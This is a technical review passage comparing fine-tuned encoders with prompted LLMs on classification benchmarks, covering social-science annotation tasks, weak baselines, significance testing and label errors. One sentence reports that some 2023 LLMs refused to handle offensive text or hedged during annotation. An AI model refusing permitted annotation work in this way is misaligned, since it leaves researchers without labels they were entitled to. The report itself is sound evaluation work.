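For several years after DeBERTa, few groups worked on encoders. Warner and colleagues revived interest in late 2024 with ModernBERT, which was pretrained on trillions of tokens, uses techniques from recent LLMs and accepts up to 8,192 tokens instead of 512. Ettin's encoders follow nearly the same recipe but use public data.

The table below compares these models with the older ones. The GLUE column averages eight of the benchmark's tasks on its development data, so it isn't comparable with the leaderboard scores of BERT and RoBERTa. Apart from the last column, the figures come from Weller and colleagues and from *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026). The last column comes from *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System*, in which Xu and Quispe (2026) fine-tuned six encoders on 4,611 texts to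 sort software projects into 19 industries. They tested the encoders on 1,318 texts, and their F1 is weighted by how common each label is.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | GLUE average | Industry F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.7 | – |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 86.4 | 84.26 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | – | 86.45 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 183 | 88.1 | 85.68 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 400 | – | 85.07 |
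| ModernBERT-base | 149 | 88.4 | 84.63 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 | 90.4 | 84.16 |
| Ettin encoder, 150 million | 150 | 88.9 | – |
| Ettin encoder, 400 million | 400 | 90.8 | – |

On GLUE, the newer encoders are clearly better than BERT and RoBERTa-base but hardly better than DeBERTaV3, from 2021. On the industry labels, RoBERTa-large, from 2019, came first and ModernBERT-large came last. Xu and Quispe think larger models may overfit on so few examples.

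The ranking is tentative because RoBERTa-large and ModernBERT-large differ by about 28 projects and each model was trained once, with the same settings for all. Xu and Quispe also cut every text to 512 tokens, which removed ModernBERT's main advantage. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels, and human reviewers judged 97% of a sample to be correct.

ModernBERT's gains are much larger on search. After the same further training, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on a standard set of search tasks and ModernBERT-base scored 41.6. Shtopko and colleagues attribute the gap to DeBERTaV3's pretraining, which uses ELECTRA's task of spotting replaced words. This task trains the model to tell near-synonyms apart, which helps classification, but does not train its final layer to record what each word is.

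They added a task that makes the final layer keep that information. Their English model, EdgeCoder, averaged 86.0 on GLUE with 31 million parameters, more than BERT-base with 110 million. Progress seems easiest with small models. Among the Ettin encoders, each doubling in size between 17 and 68 million parameters added about four points on GLUE, while going from 400 million to 1 billion added 0.8.

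*NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) describes other recent encoders: EuroBERT and mmBERT, which cover more languages, and LFM2.5-Encoder and BidirLM, two families converted from decoders. Lac and Wu's own model reads page images together with text. They evaluated it on document search, so it adds no evidence about classification.

### How much training, architecture and size each contribute

Most of the gap between encoders and prompted LLMs on topic labels comes from training on the task. On the twenty newsgroups, fine-tuning added 39 points to the smaller Llama 3's score, which put it 3.5 points ahead of RoBERTa-large. Training will account for less of the gap with a stronger LLM, which starts from a higher prompted score. Even so, GPT-4 was eight points behind RoBERTa-large on that task, and no fine-tuned Llama 3 was behind it.

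On the one task where researchers have matched everything except architecture, the encoder scores two to four points higher than the decoder, but a larger decoder can close that gap. On MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2, between the decoders with 400 million parameters (88.2) and 1 billion (89.9). A decoder would therefore need roughly three to seven times as many parameters to match the encoder. The LLMs that developers usually fine-tune are about 60 times the size of BERT, so it isn't surprising that they often beat encoders when the labels are consistent enough for a better model to score higher.

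An encoder as large as today's LLMs might do better still. Weller and colleagues expect a 3-billion-parameter encoder to beat the decoder-based models of 7 billion or more that lead the rankings for search and text comparison. But their largest encoder had 1 billion parameters, and it led the matching decoder on MNLI by 1.9 points, down from 3.1 at 400 million.

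## Repeated tests on researchers' own annotation tasks

Most comparisons of encoders and prompted LLMs are run once, with the models available at the time, so one that found an encoder ahead in 2023 can't show that it still is. Checking requires testing newer LLMs on the same texts. Social science is a good field for this because its researchers label large collections of text, for example to find out which tweets support a candidate, and have published many of the labels.

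### The test in 2023

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, tested 13 LLMs on 25 tasks from that field. Twenty were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two posts, whether a Wikipedia discussion will turn hostile, or which tactic a Reddit user uses to ask strangers for a free pizza. The other five involved writing summaries or explanations.

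For comparison, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each task. They tried four learning rates, four batch sizes and four training lengths, chose the settings by F1 on validation texts, and averaged three runs. The LLMs got no labelled examples in the main test. Their prompts were multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. GPT-3.5 rephrased each prompt four times, and the reported score is the average over all five wordings.

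Each test set had at most 500 texts, usually with about the same number for every label, so RoBERTa gained nothing from having learned how common each label is.

RoBERTa scored higher than every prompted model on 12 of the 17 tasks that can now be compared across the years. Ziems and colleagues concluded that an LLM could join a team of human annotators but not replace it. On one task, spotting misleading news headlines, the best LLM agreed with the dataset's labels slightly more than the original annotators had agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.51. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

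### The same texts in September 2026

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reran 18 of the classification tasks with 19 newer LLMs, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and several Gemini models. It used the same 7,977 test texts and the prompts that Ziems and colleagues released, with one added line asking how confident the model was. The RoBERTa scores come from the 2023 paper, which has none for matching film characters to stock types, so RoBERTa can be compared with the new models on 17 tasks.

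The best 2026 LLM beat 2023's GPT-4 on every task except character types and stance, which means judging whether a tweet is for or against someone. But on 9 of the 17 tasks, RoBERTa still scored higher than all 19 new models. The table shows macro-F1 for eight tasks, ordered from RoBERTa's largest lead to its largest deficit:

| Task | Random guessing | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best prompted model of 2023 | Best LLM of 2026 |
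|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy in replies to people seeking support | 33.3 | 71.6 | 6.4 | 35.9 | 31.4 |
| Emotion in tweets | 16.7 | 71.6 | 50.6 | 70.8 | 61.9 |
| Politeness of requests | 33.3 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 67.8 |
| Type of figurative language | 25.0 | 99.2 | 17.5 | 62.3 | 92.5 |
| Political leaning of news articles | 33.3 | 85.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 82.6 |
| Misleading headlines | 50.0 | 81.6 | 26.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
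| Function of a comment in a discussion | 14.3 | 49.6 | 16.7 | 50.6 | 71.1 |
| Whether a word has changed its meaning | 50.0 | 62.3 | 21.2 | 56.9 | 84.9 |

GPT-4's 2023 scores are a weak baseline for the new models because it scored below random guessing on seven of the tasks, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Ziems and colleagues noticed early on that some models hedged, refused to handle offensive text or invented labels not on the list. The best prompted model of 2023 is a fairer baseline, and the new models beat it on most tasks, including by 31 points on news articles and 28 on word meanings. On emotion and empathy, however, none of the 19 new LLMs reached the best score from 2023.

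Ibrahim and Zaki could also compare Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers with ChatGPT's text by text on 14 tasks, because Ziems and colleagues had released ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT was right on 49% of these texts and Gemini on 66%. Gemini got 1,775 texts right that ChatGPT had got wrong, but missed 719 that ChatGPT had got right. Some of ChatGPT's 719 correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since several of the tasks have only two possible answers.

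### Three scores at or near chance

On three of the eight tasks that RoBERTa lost, its score is so low that it seems to have learned almost nothing:

| Task | Random guessing | RoBERTa-large | Best LLM of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical features of Indian English | 3.3 | 3.0 | 59.8 |
| Stance towards Donald Trump | 33.3 | 36.1 | 75.8 |
| Whether an argument changed someone's mind | 50.0 | 33.3 | 75.0 |

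The score of 33.3 on arguments is what a model gets by giving every text the same answer, since half of the test arguments succeeded and half failed. A model that always answers "failed" has 100% recall and 50% precision on that label, for an F1 of 66.7. Its F1 on the other label is 0, so the average is 33.3.

Something similar probably happened with Indian English. Ibrahim and Zaki also ran a small Qwen model, which got 44% of the sentences right with a macro-F1 of 2.7. If one of the 23 labels covers 44% of the sentences, a model that always chooses it has an F1 of 61.1 on that label and 0 on the rest, for a macro-F1 of 61.1 / 23 = 2.7. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was only slightly higher, at 3.0.

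Ziems and colleagues' description of the training doesn't explain these scores. The low stance score may be due to the choice of test texts. The dataset covers six targets, including atheism and abortion, but the test used only tweets about Trump. If RoBERTa was trained on tweets about the other five, it was tested on a target that was not in its training data. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2016 classifier that scored 67.8 on stance detection, so a trained model can evidently do much better on this type of task.

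They also list the tasks on which their RoBERTa equalled or beat the best published result. The list leaves out Indian English and stance but includes persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 33.3.

Undertrained baselines usually make the newer method look better, and here they account for three of the LLMs' wins. Without those three tasks, RoBERTa leads on 9 of 14. The table gives the corresponding counts for other comparisons. Jev, in the last row, is the decision model that Iqbal and colleagues compared with DeBERTa.

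| Opponent | RoBERTa higher | Opponent higher, all 17 tasks | Opponent higher, without the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model of 2023 on each task | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Best LLM of 2026 on each task | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash on every task | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Jev on every task | 11 | 6 | 3 |

The encoder now leads on 9 of the 14 tasks, down from 12 three years ago, and many of its remaining leads are small. On classifying the political leaning of news articles, RoBERTa led the best prompted model by 33.6 points in 2023 and now leads by 2.5. On identifying Wikipedia administrators from their comments, its lead fell from 15.8 points to 1.6.

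With 500 test texts, the margin of error for a single score near 70 is about four points. Seven of the 14 gaps are smaller than that, so RoBERTa and the best LLM are close to tied on those tasks. RoBERTa is clearly ahead on empathy, emotion, politeness and figurative language, and the best LLM is clearly ahead on word meanings, comment functions and persuasion tactics.

### Conditions that helped or hurt each side

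Taking the best of 19 LLMs on each task favours the LLMs, as Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge. The highest of 19 scores is partly luck, and a researcher with unlabelled texts has to choose a model before knowing the scores. But using only Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest median score, just lowers the number of tasks on which an LLM beats RoBERTa from eight to seven of the 17. The datasets are also public and older than the LLMs, so some of the answers may have been in the LLMs' training data.

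The LLMs were also at a disadvantage because their prompts included no labeled examples and the OpenAI and Gemini models ran at low reasoning effort. Longer reasoning adds a point or less on average in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, so the low setting probably lowered scores only slightly on most tasks. The lack of examples may have lowered them more. Ziems and colleagues got small, inconsistent gains from adding three or five examples to prompts for the open FLAN models, but choosing examples that resemble the text being classified has worked much better in other studies.

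The prompts also dated from 2023. To test whether the answer format was lowering Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores, Ibrahim and Zaki forced it to choose from a fixed list of options. Its median score rose from 66.9 to 67.6, but the change didn't affect whether it scored above or below RoBERTa on any of the 17 tasks.

The encoder, RoBERTa-large, was also at a disadvantage because it dates from 2019 and was not replaced with a newer model. DeBERTaV3, for example, might have won some of the close tasks.

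### Where each kind of model is ahead

The largest gap, on empathy, probably comes from how the researchers define the label. The task covers one part of empathy, whether a reply in an online support community explores the other person's situation. Replies with specific questions count as strong exploration, replies with general questions as weak, and the rest as none. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly labelled 91% of the replies with no exploration but only 4% of those with strong exploration.

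All 19 LLMs scored below chance on this task, as did nearly all of the smaller decision models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the problem lies in the concept rather than in any one company's model. But all of these models received the question as Ziems and colleagues had worded it in 2023, so the wording may explain the low scores. RoBERTa didn't depend on that wording because it could learn from labelled replies what the annotators counted as exploration.

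The emotion labels are unreliable. The tweets are only "weakly labelled", meaning experts didn't label them one by one. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 tweets that all the models had got wrong, and judged that at least 18 had the wrong label. Fine-tuning can teach an encoder to reproduce systematic labelling errors, which a prompted LLM has no way to learn. Two small decision models from 2026 scored 81.0 and 76.6 on this task, above RoBERTa, but did badly on most of the others. They may have been trained on this dataset, which is public.

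The figurative language task requires a model to tell sarcasm, similes, metaphors and idioms apart. RoBERTa could use simple cues, such as the "like" or "as" that similes usually contain. In 2023 the LLMs often labeled similes as metaphors, which is defensible in ordinary English but wrong in this dataset.

The LLMs succeed most clearly at recognising when a word has changed its meaning. One example pairs a post about "impostor syndrome" with one about running from an "impostor" in a game. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on a similar task in 2020, and fine-tuned RoBERTa reached only 62.3 on this one. Judging meaning in context seems to depend more on general knowledge of the language than on any labelling convention.

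The result on persuasion tactics is harder to explain. Ziems and colleagues thought that LLMs struggled with expert categories that use words in unusual ways, and the categories for the pizza requests do this. For example, "There is a Pizza Hut and a Dominos near me" counts as evidence because it gives a concrete fact. Yet the best LLM scored 72.4 and RoBERTa 52.0. Newer LLMs can evidently apply some expert schemes without examples, so the presence of specialist terms no longer predicts which kind of model will score higher.

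### Decision models

Ibrahim and Zaki were mainly interested in decision models such as Jev. These compute the probabilities of all the options in one pass, so they are fast and cheap and can't give an answer outside the list. Jev's maker, TypeSafe, says it trained the model to give probabilities that match how often its answers are right, but hasn't published the method. Labelling all 7,977 texts cost $0.21 with Jev, compared with $0.34 for the cheapest LLM and $62.99 for Claude Fable 5.1. In the main analysis, which excluded three tasks used as a pilot, Jev scored lower than the best LLM on 14 of the 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 macro-F1 points.

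To measure how well calibrated the models were, Ibrahim and Zaki sorted each model's answers into 15 bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, and the last part is the gap between the share of correct answers in the band and their average confidence. The 19 LLMs had to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and Jev's median error of 0.157 was lower than that of 16 of them. Claude Opus 5 had a much lower error, 0.066. On empathy, Jev's error was 0.538. It gave a confidence of at least 90% to 78% of the replies and got only 38% of those right, so a researcher who relied on its confidence would have accepted mostly wrong labels.

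On most tasks, Jev's confidence was still useful for deciding which texts to send to a second model. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 80% and sent the other texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, which cost almost twice as much.

The special training may not matter most in these models. Among 11 open decision systems, the highest median score, 55.0, came from an ordinary Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and no extra training. The software read the probability the model gave to each option's letter. Jev's median was 58.1.

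### Results from other fields

Citation intent, the reason why one scientific paper cites another, is also a task that several groups have tested on the same datasets. Bezerra and Amancio summarise a 2025 study by Koloveas and colleagues, who used the same two datasets and also tested open LLMs. The results are in macro-F1:

| Method | Six reasons (ACL-ARC) | Three reasons (SciCite) |
|---|---|---|
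| Best prompted LLM, Koloveas and colleagues, 2025 | 63.7 | 78.3 |
| Best prompted LLM, Bezerra and Amancio, November 2026 | 62 | 76 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, 2025 | 68.5 | 86.8 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder, November 2026 | 70 | 85 |

Prompting doesn't seem to have improved at all between the two studies, but both used small models, so the result is weak evidence about models like GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. The studies also used different test samples. The fine-tuned models' scores are close together, which again suggests that training on the labels matters more than the type of model.

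LLMs do better in other fields. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, from November 2025, compares fine-tuned encoders with prompted LLMs on classifying texts by sentiment, topic and genre. The LLMs often matched or beat the encoders without being given any examples. Results from 2026 on classifying emotions differ even within one field. Fine-tuned encoders were slightly ahead in the tests by Piccolo and colleagues, but a prompted Gemini model was far ahead on the app reviews that Motger and colleagues used.

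Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the training sets. The app reviews included too few examples of the rare emotions for an encoder to learn them well, whereas an LLM has already learned roughly what "disgust" means.

The choice of LLM can also change the result. Citation researchers often use small open models because they can run them on their own machines and repeat the experiment exactly. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests on the political leaning of news articles, the 19 LLMs scored from 46.0 (Llama 4 Scout) to 82.6 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A study that used only Llama 4 Scout would have found the encoder 39 points ahead instead of 2.5.

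The fields also differ in how much of the labelling convention goes into the prompt. For the app reviews, Gemini's prompt included the annotators' guidelines. In the citation study, adding label definitions to a prompt with three examples raised the SciCite score by 9.5 points for one model and 2.8 for another. The social science prompts list the options but omit much of the detail in the researchers' coding manuals. LLMs might do better on politeness or empathy with the full manual in the prompt, but Ibrahim and Zaki didn't test that.

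## Errors in the scores: tuning, chance, labels and leaked test data

Many gaps between encoders and LLMs are only a few points. Careless training of the baseline can produce a gap of that size, and so can a lucky draw of test texts, annotator mistakes or a test set the LLM has already seen. RoBERTa's near-chance scores in the social science tests were an extreme case, and most such faults are smaller and harder to notice.

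### One model with scores thirteen points apart

Scherp and colleagues collected the accuracies that different papers had published for BERT-base, the smaller BERT, and then trained the model again with another learning rate. The scores range from 60.46 to 73.54 on ohsumed, the collection of medical abstracts, and from 76.13 to 86.86 on Movie Reviews. The lowest scores are about the same as those of logistic regression on word counts (61.14 and 76.28). The highest ohsumed score is above that of every graph network in the review.

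Most of the scores come from papers that introduced a new method and ran BERT as the baseline. AM-BERT adds attention matrices to BERT, while BertGCN, ConTextING and GLTC are graph methods. *Simple-Sampling and Hard-Mixup with Prototypes to Rebalance Contrastive Learning for Text Classification* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SharpReCL, a way of training BERT on unevenly distributed classes.

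| Where the BERT-base score comes from | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | 20 Newsgroups | ohsumed | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review's new run | 3.5 | 87.31 | 73.54 | 86.86 |
| Galke and Scherp | 5 | 87.21 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| AM-BERT paper | 2 | 85.20 | 70.53 | 85.71 |
| BertGCN paper | 1 | 85.3 | 70.5 | 85.7 |
| ConTextING paper | 1 | 84.54 | 68.74 | 85.88 |
| SharpReCL paper | 5 | – | 65.71 | – |
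| GLTC paper | not given | – | 60.46 | 76.13 |

If η is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, a basic training step changes the weights *w* to

w − η · g

If the learning rate is too low, training can end before the model has adapted to the task, and if it is too high, the steps can wreck what the model learned in pretraining. Lowering the rate from 5 to 3.5, with everything else the same, raised BERT's accuracy by 2.1 points on ohsumed but only 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups. DistilBERT was more sensitive, and lowering its rate from 5 to 4.5 added 2.6 points on ohsumed and 1.6 on R52, but almost nothing on R8 or Movie Reviews. Ohsumed has the smallest training set of the five datasets, and DistilBERT was trained on it in batches of 128 texts, so training took only about 270 steps.

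Even the gain of 2.1 points changes a ranking. On ohsumed, the graph network MHGAT scores 72.88, which is above BERT's 71.46 in the review's main table but below BERT's higher score of 73.54. That higher score may be slightly too high, though, because Scherp and colleagues describe setting aside validation texts only for their multi-label models. If they chose the single-label learning rates by test accuracy, the best score from several attempts would be partly due to luck.

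The learning rate doesn't explain all the differences in scores. The review and the BertGCN paper used the same rate for RoBERTa but got 75.08 and 70.7 on ohsumed. Batch size, the number of training passes or the maximum text length could account for that gap.

GLTC shows what a weak baseline can do for a new method. Its developers reported 71.82 on ohsumed, eleven points above their own BERT but almost two below the best BERT in the table. On Movie Reviews GLTC led its own BERT by four points and trails the best one by more than six. Scherp and colleagues suspect that the GLTC developers used too high a learning rate. They use the term "baseline nerfing" for weak baselines like this and note that it can be accidental. (The developers also preprocessed the texts in an unusual way, which may have hurt BERT.)

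### A Llama that read only titles

The SharpReCL paper also reports that a fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 68.02 on ohsumed, higher than the BERT score in the same paper but lower than the BERT score in the review. The obvious explanation seems to be that one model or the other was poorly tuned.

There is a different explanation in an appendix to the paper, where Li and colleagues write that their version of ohsumed contains only the titles, which average 6.8 words. The abstracts in the review average 285 words. Li and colleagues' BERT does not seem to have been badly trained, because with the same learning rate it scored 95.55 on R52, close to the 96.17 that Galke and Scherp's scored. The gap of almost six points on ohsumed therefore probably comes from the missing abstracts.

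So the review compares Llama given titles with BERT given abstracts. The same problem affects its ohsumed scores for fine-tuned GPT-3.5, Bloom and Llama 2, which come from the same paper. Scherp and colleagues had excluded papers that altered the datasets, but this alteration appears only in a short note at the back. Without the SharpReCL and GLTC rows, BERT's scores on ohsumed range from 68.74 to 73.54, a spread of about five points instead of thirteen.

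The paper's own comparison is still valid for titles, where Llama 3 beat BERT by 2.3 points, averaged over ten runs of each. But SharpReCL, which trains the same BERT with an extra objective that draws texts with the same label closer together, reached 68.44. Changing how BERT was trained helped slightly more than replacing it with a model about 70 times as large. For full abstracts, the benchmark by Cunha and colleagues is better evidence, and there a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 beat RoBERTa.

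### How large a lead can arise by chance

A test set is only a sample of the texts a model might face. If the model classifies a share *p* of all such texts correctly, its accuracy on *n* of them will vary around *p* with a standard error of

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a model labels each text correctly with probability *p*, its accuracy on *n* independent texts has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On the 4,043 test abstracts of ohsumed, RGPT, the ensemble of seven fine-tuned Llama 2 models, scored 77.41 with a standard error of 0.66 points, and DeBERTa scored 75.94 with a standard error of 0.67 points.

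If the two models make unrelated mistakes, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.66² + 0.67²) = 0.94 points. RGPT's lead of 1.47 points is about 1.6 times that. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 3.3, so the lead could be due to chance. The same calculation can be applied to other leads among the single-label results:

| Lead | Test texts | Points | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
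|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa over GPT-3.5 with random examples, R8 | 2,189 | 6.72 | 0.65 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with CARP over DeBERTa, Movie Reviews | 3,554 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 over BERT, ohsumed titles | 4,043 | 2.31 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with CARP over RoBERTa-large, Movie Reviews | 3,554 | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| RGPT over DeBERTa, ohsumed | 4,043 | 1.47 | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| RoBERTa over GPT-3.5 with CARP, R52 | 2,568 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.4 |

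Researchers usually call a lead significant when it exceeds about two standard errors. By that rule, GPT-3.5 prompted with random examples scored significantly lower on R8, but the gap on R52 is too small to tell which system is better.

These standard errors are probably too large, because both models in each row faced the same texts. Some abstracts are easy and both models get them right, and some are so ambiguous that both get them wrong. A paired test such as McNemar's uses only the texts on which exactly one model is right. If RGPT alone is right on *b* abstracts and DeBERTa alone on *c*, the lead is (b − c) / n and its standard error is about √(b + c) / n. RGPT's lead amounts to 59 abstracts, so b − c is 59. The strength of the evidence depends on b + c, which is unknown:

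| Abstracts on which exactly one model is right | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,447 (unrelated mistakes) | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| 901 | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| 501 | 0.55 | 2.6 |

Two models trained on the same 3,357 labelled abstracts probably make many of the same mistakes, so RGPT's lead might well be significant in a paired test. But Zhang and colleagues, who built RGPT, probably copied DeBERTa's score and so had no DeBERTa answers to pair with RGPT's.

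Zhang and colleagues write that they settled on seven models because of the strong results. Their average accuracy over four datasets was 90.67% with six models and 91.99% with seven, a gain about as large as the lead on ohsumed. If those were test scores, part of the lead comes from choosing the number of models after seeing the results.

The standard error of macro-F1 has no equally simple formula, so researchers often use a bootstrap. Bezerra and Amancio drew 10,000 random samples from their test items, allowing repeats, and recalculated both models' scores on each one. The spread of the 10,000 differences shows how much the lead depends on which items are in the test. Their test of classifying citations by six reasons for citing had only 92 items, too few to tell whether six examples in the prompt worked better than three. An accuracy of 70% on 92 items has a standard error of 4.8 points.

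### Retraining and serving the same model

Fine-tuning starts from random weights in the output layer and shuffles the training texts, so the same procedure gives a slightly different model each time. In the five runs that Scherp and colleagues made on ohsumed, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.33 points for DeBERTa and 2.11 for ALBERT, a compressed relative of BERT. Published deviations can be wrong too. The review reports the same average score for RoBERTa on ohsumed in two tables, but with a standard deviation of 0.03 in one and 0.42 in the other.

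The average of five DeBERTa runs has a standard error of 0.33 / √5, or 0.15 points, from retraining, compared with 0.67 from the choice of test abstracts. Extra runs would shrink the 0.15 but not the 0.67, because every run is tested on the same 4,043 abstracts. A paper that reports "±0.2 over five runs" therefore doesn't show how much the score might change on a different sample of texts.

Even after training, a model can give the same text different labels on different runs. *Same Text, Different Prediction* examines this with 180 small classifiers, some built like BERT and some like GPT-2, trained from scratch on five sentiment, emotion and news datasets. The researchers kept each model and text fixed and changed only how the software ran the model.

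Padding had the largest effect. Software that classifies several texts at once adds blank tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The GPT-2 models had the blanks in front and numbered positions from the start of the padded text, so adding blanks shifted every word's position. Changing the padded length changed their label in about one comparison in five. The BERT models had the blanks at the end, and their labels never changed. Qwen3's labels didn't change either. It also had the blanks in front, but it represents positions by the distance between tokens, so the fault comes from a particular design and not from decoders in general.

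Rounding causes smaller changes. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of adding can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on how many texts are processed together. Changing the number of texts altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons at full precision, but with numbers stored in a shorter 16-bit format, one probability moved by 56.7 percentage points.

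Moving the models from a GPU to a CPU, with weights rounded to 8-bit integers, changed about 0.3% of the labels predicted by the BERT models. It changed about 2% for models that read the text and then predict a label token, the type closest to a prompted LLM, and 5.6% for models that score the text under each label.

Rounding can change the predicted label only when the top two labels have similar probabilities. If a model gives delivery 67%, refund 24% and fraud 9%, the top two are 43 points apart, so at least 21.5 points of probability would have to move between labels to change the answer. Some flips correct errors and others introduce them, so changing 2% of the labels usually changes accuracy by much less than two points.

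The study didn't measure prompted LLMs, but it cites work by Pape and colleagues on text generation, where changing only the serving software shifted benchmark scores by several points, and by 16.6 points in one case. Users of a commercial LLM can't see or control such changes, whereas a researcher with an encoder can keep the same software and repeat the test exactly.

### What mistakes in the labels do to a comparison

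Accuracy measures agreement with the annotators, who also make mistakes. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) describes an audit of the IMDB test reviews by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller. They used confident learning, which flags items whose label conflicts with a trained model's confident predictions, and paid online workers to check the flagged reviews. They found a non-negligible number of label errors.

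The workers who checked the labels were also unreliable. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that some spent implausibly little time on a review. When the researchers had the flagged reviews judged again under a better procedure, agreement among workers rose from a kappa of 0.131 to 0.464 on IMDB and from 0.014 to 0.556 on Amazon reviews. Agreement on each full dataset should be much higher, because the flagged reviews are the doubtful ones. Still, a "corrected" label is often the majority opinion on a mixed review.

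Random mistakes hurt every model about equally. In a two-label task where a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy *a* gets a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, true accuracies of 95% and 92% are measured as 90.5% and 87.8%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7, and the order stays the same.

Consistent mistakes can reverse the order, because an encoder can learn them. Cross-entropy loss penalises the encoder whenever it disagrees with the annotators, whether or not they were right. Suppose the shop's written policy files empty boxes under refund, but its staff have been marking them as delivery. Of 1,000 test messages, 50 are about empty boxes. The encoder and the LLM both get 874 of the other 950 right. On the 50, the encoder has learned the staff's habit and answers "delivery" 40 times, while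 the LLM follows the ordinary meaning of the words and answers "refund" 40 times:

| Model | Accuracy with the staff's labels | Accuracy with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 91.4% | 88.4% |
| LLM | 88.4% | 91.4% |

It's impossible to tell from the test alone whether a label like this is a mistake or a deliberate rule. If the shop wants empty boxes classified under delivery, the encoder is right and its lead is real.

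AG News has a boundary of this kind. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) analyses a fine-tuned BERT that got 475 of the 7,600 test stories wrong. The researchers grouped the stories according to which training examples had most influenced the model's answers. Nine groups, with 452 stories in total, contained more than 90% of the mistakes. In one group of 45, the annotators had labelled every story "business" and BERT had labelled them all "world". These included a report on sales at the British grocer Tesco and another on the Nigerian Senate approving a claim against Shell. The researchers suggest that BERT may treat a country's name as a sign of world news. Many readers would also be unsure how to label the Shell story. BERT did not learn this boundary from its many training stories, so an LLM given only the four label names is even less likely to find it.

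Emotion labels are even less certain. GoEmotions consists of Reddit comments taken out of their discussions, and *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites evidence that more than one of the dataset's 28 labels fits a comment when the reader lacks the context. The paper's RoBERTa model, pretrained for emotions and then fine-tuned on GoEmotions, reached a macro-F1 of only 0.55. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) found no clear agreed emotion for many of the utterances in four conversation datasets, and rescored eight LLMs by accepting any label that at least one human annotator had chosen.

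### Whether corrected labels favour the LLM

The shop example suggests that correcting labels should raise the scores of prompted LLMs and lower those of encoders trained on the old labels. There is evidence for each prediction, but none of these studies tests both kinds of model before and after a correction.

The evidence for the LLMs comes from *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), which relabelled tweets by taking each author's other tweets into account. GPT-4o's accuracy on stance was 64.77% with the original labels and 87.58% with the new ones. Some of the 23-point difference may come from a change in the task, since the new labels seem to describe what a person thinks and the old ones what a single tweet expresses.

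*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) gave an LLM a text with its existing label, asked it to label the text, and treated the existing label as suspect if the LLM did not repeat it. Human judges tended to prefer the replacements that GPT-4 and GPT-4o proposed in these cases, although they did not prefer the models' ordinary predictions to the original labels. A BERT-based classifier trained on the original GoEmotions labels had a micro-F1 of 65.2. With replacements apparently made only in the training labels, it fell to 64.2. On a second emotion dataset it fell from 68.9 to 68.0. The classifier seems to have lost points for learning labels that people considered better, because the test still used the old ones.

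*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) reports more mixed results. The researchers used an LLM to revise suspicious training labels in three emotion datasets, then scored the retrained classifiers on each dataset's unchanged test labels. Scores rose slightly on GoEmotions and fell on BRIGHTER, while on XED some rose and others fell. Revising the training labels should raise scores if the errors in them are mostly random, but lower them if the errors reflect a labeling habit that the test labels share.

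A label can be right even when an LLM disagrees with it. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares LLM annotations with human judgments on GoEmotions and another dataset, and finds that they differ systematically, most of all for emotions that depend on what a speaker implies. Using an LLM to relabel a test set could therefore replace the annotators' labeling patterns with the LLM's own, which would raise the scores of other LLMs that share those patterns.

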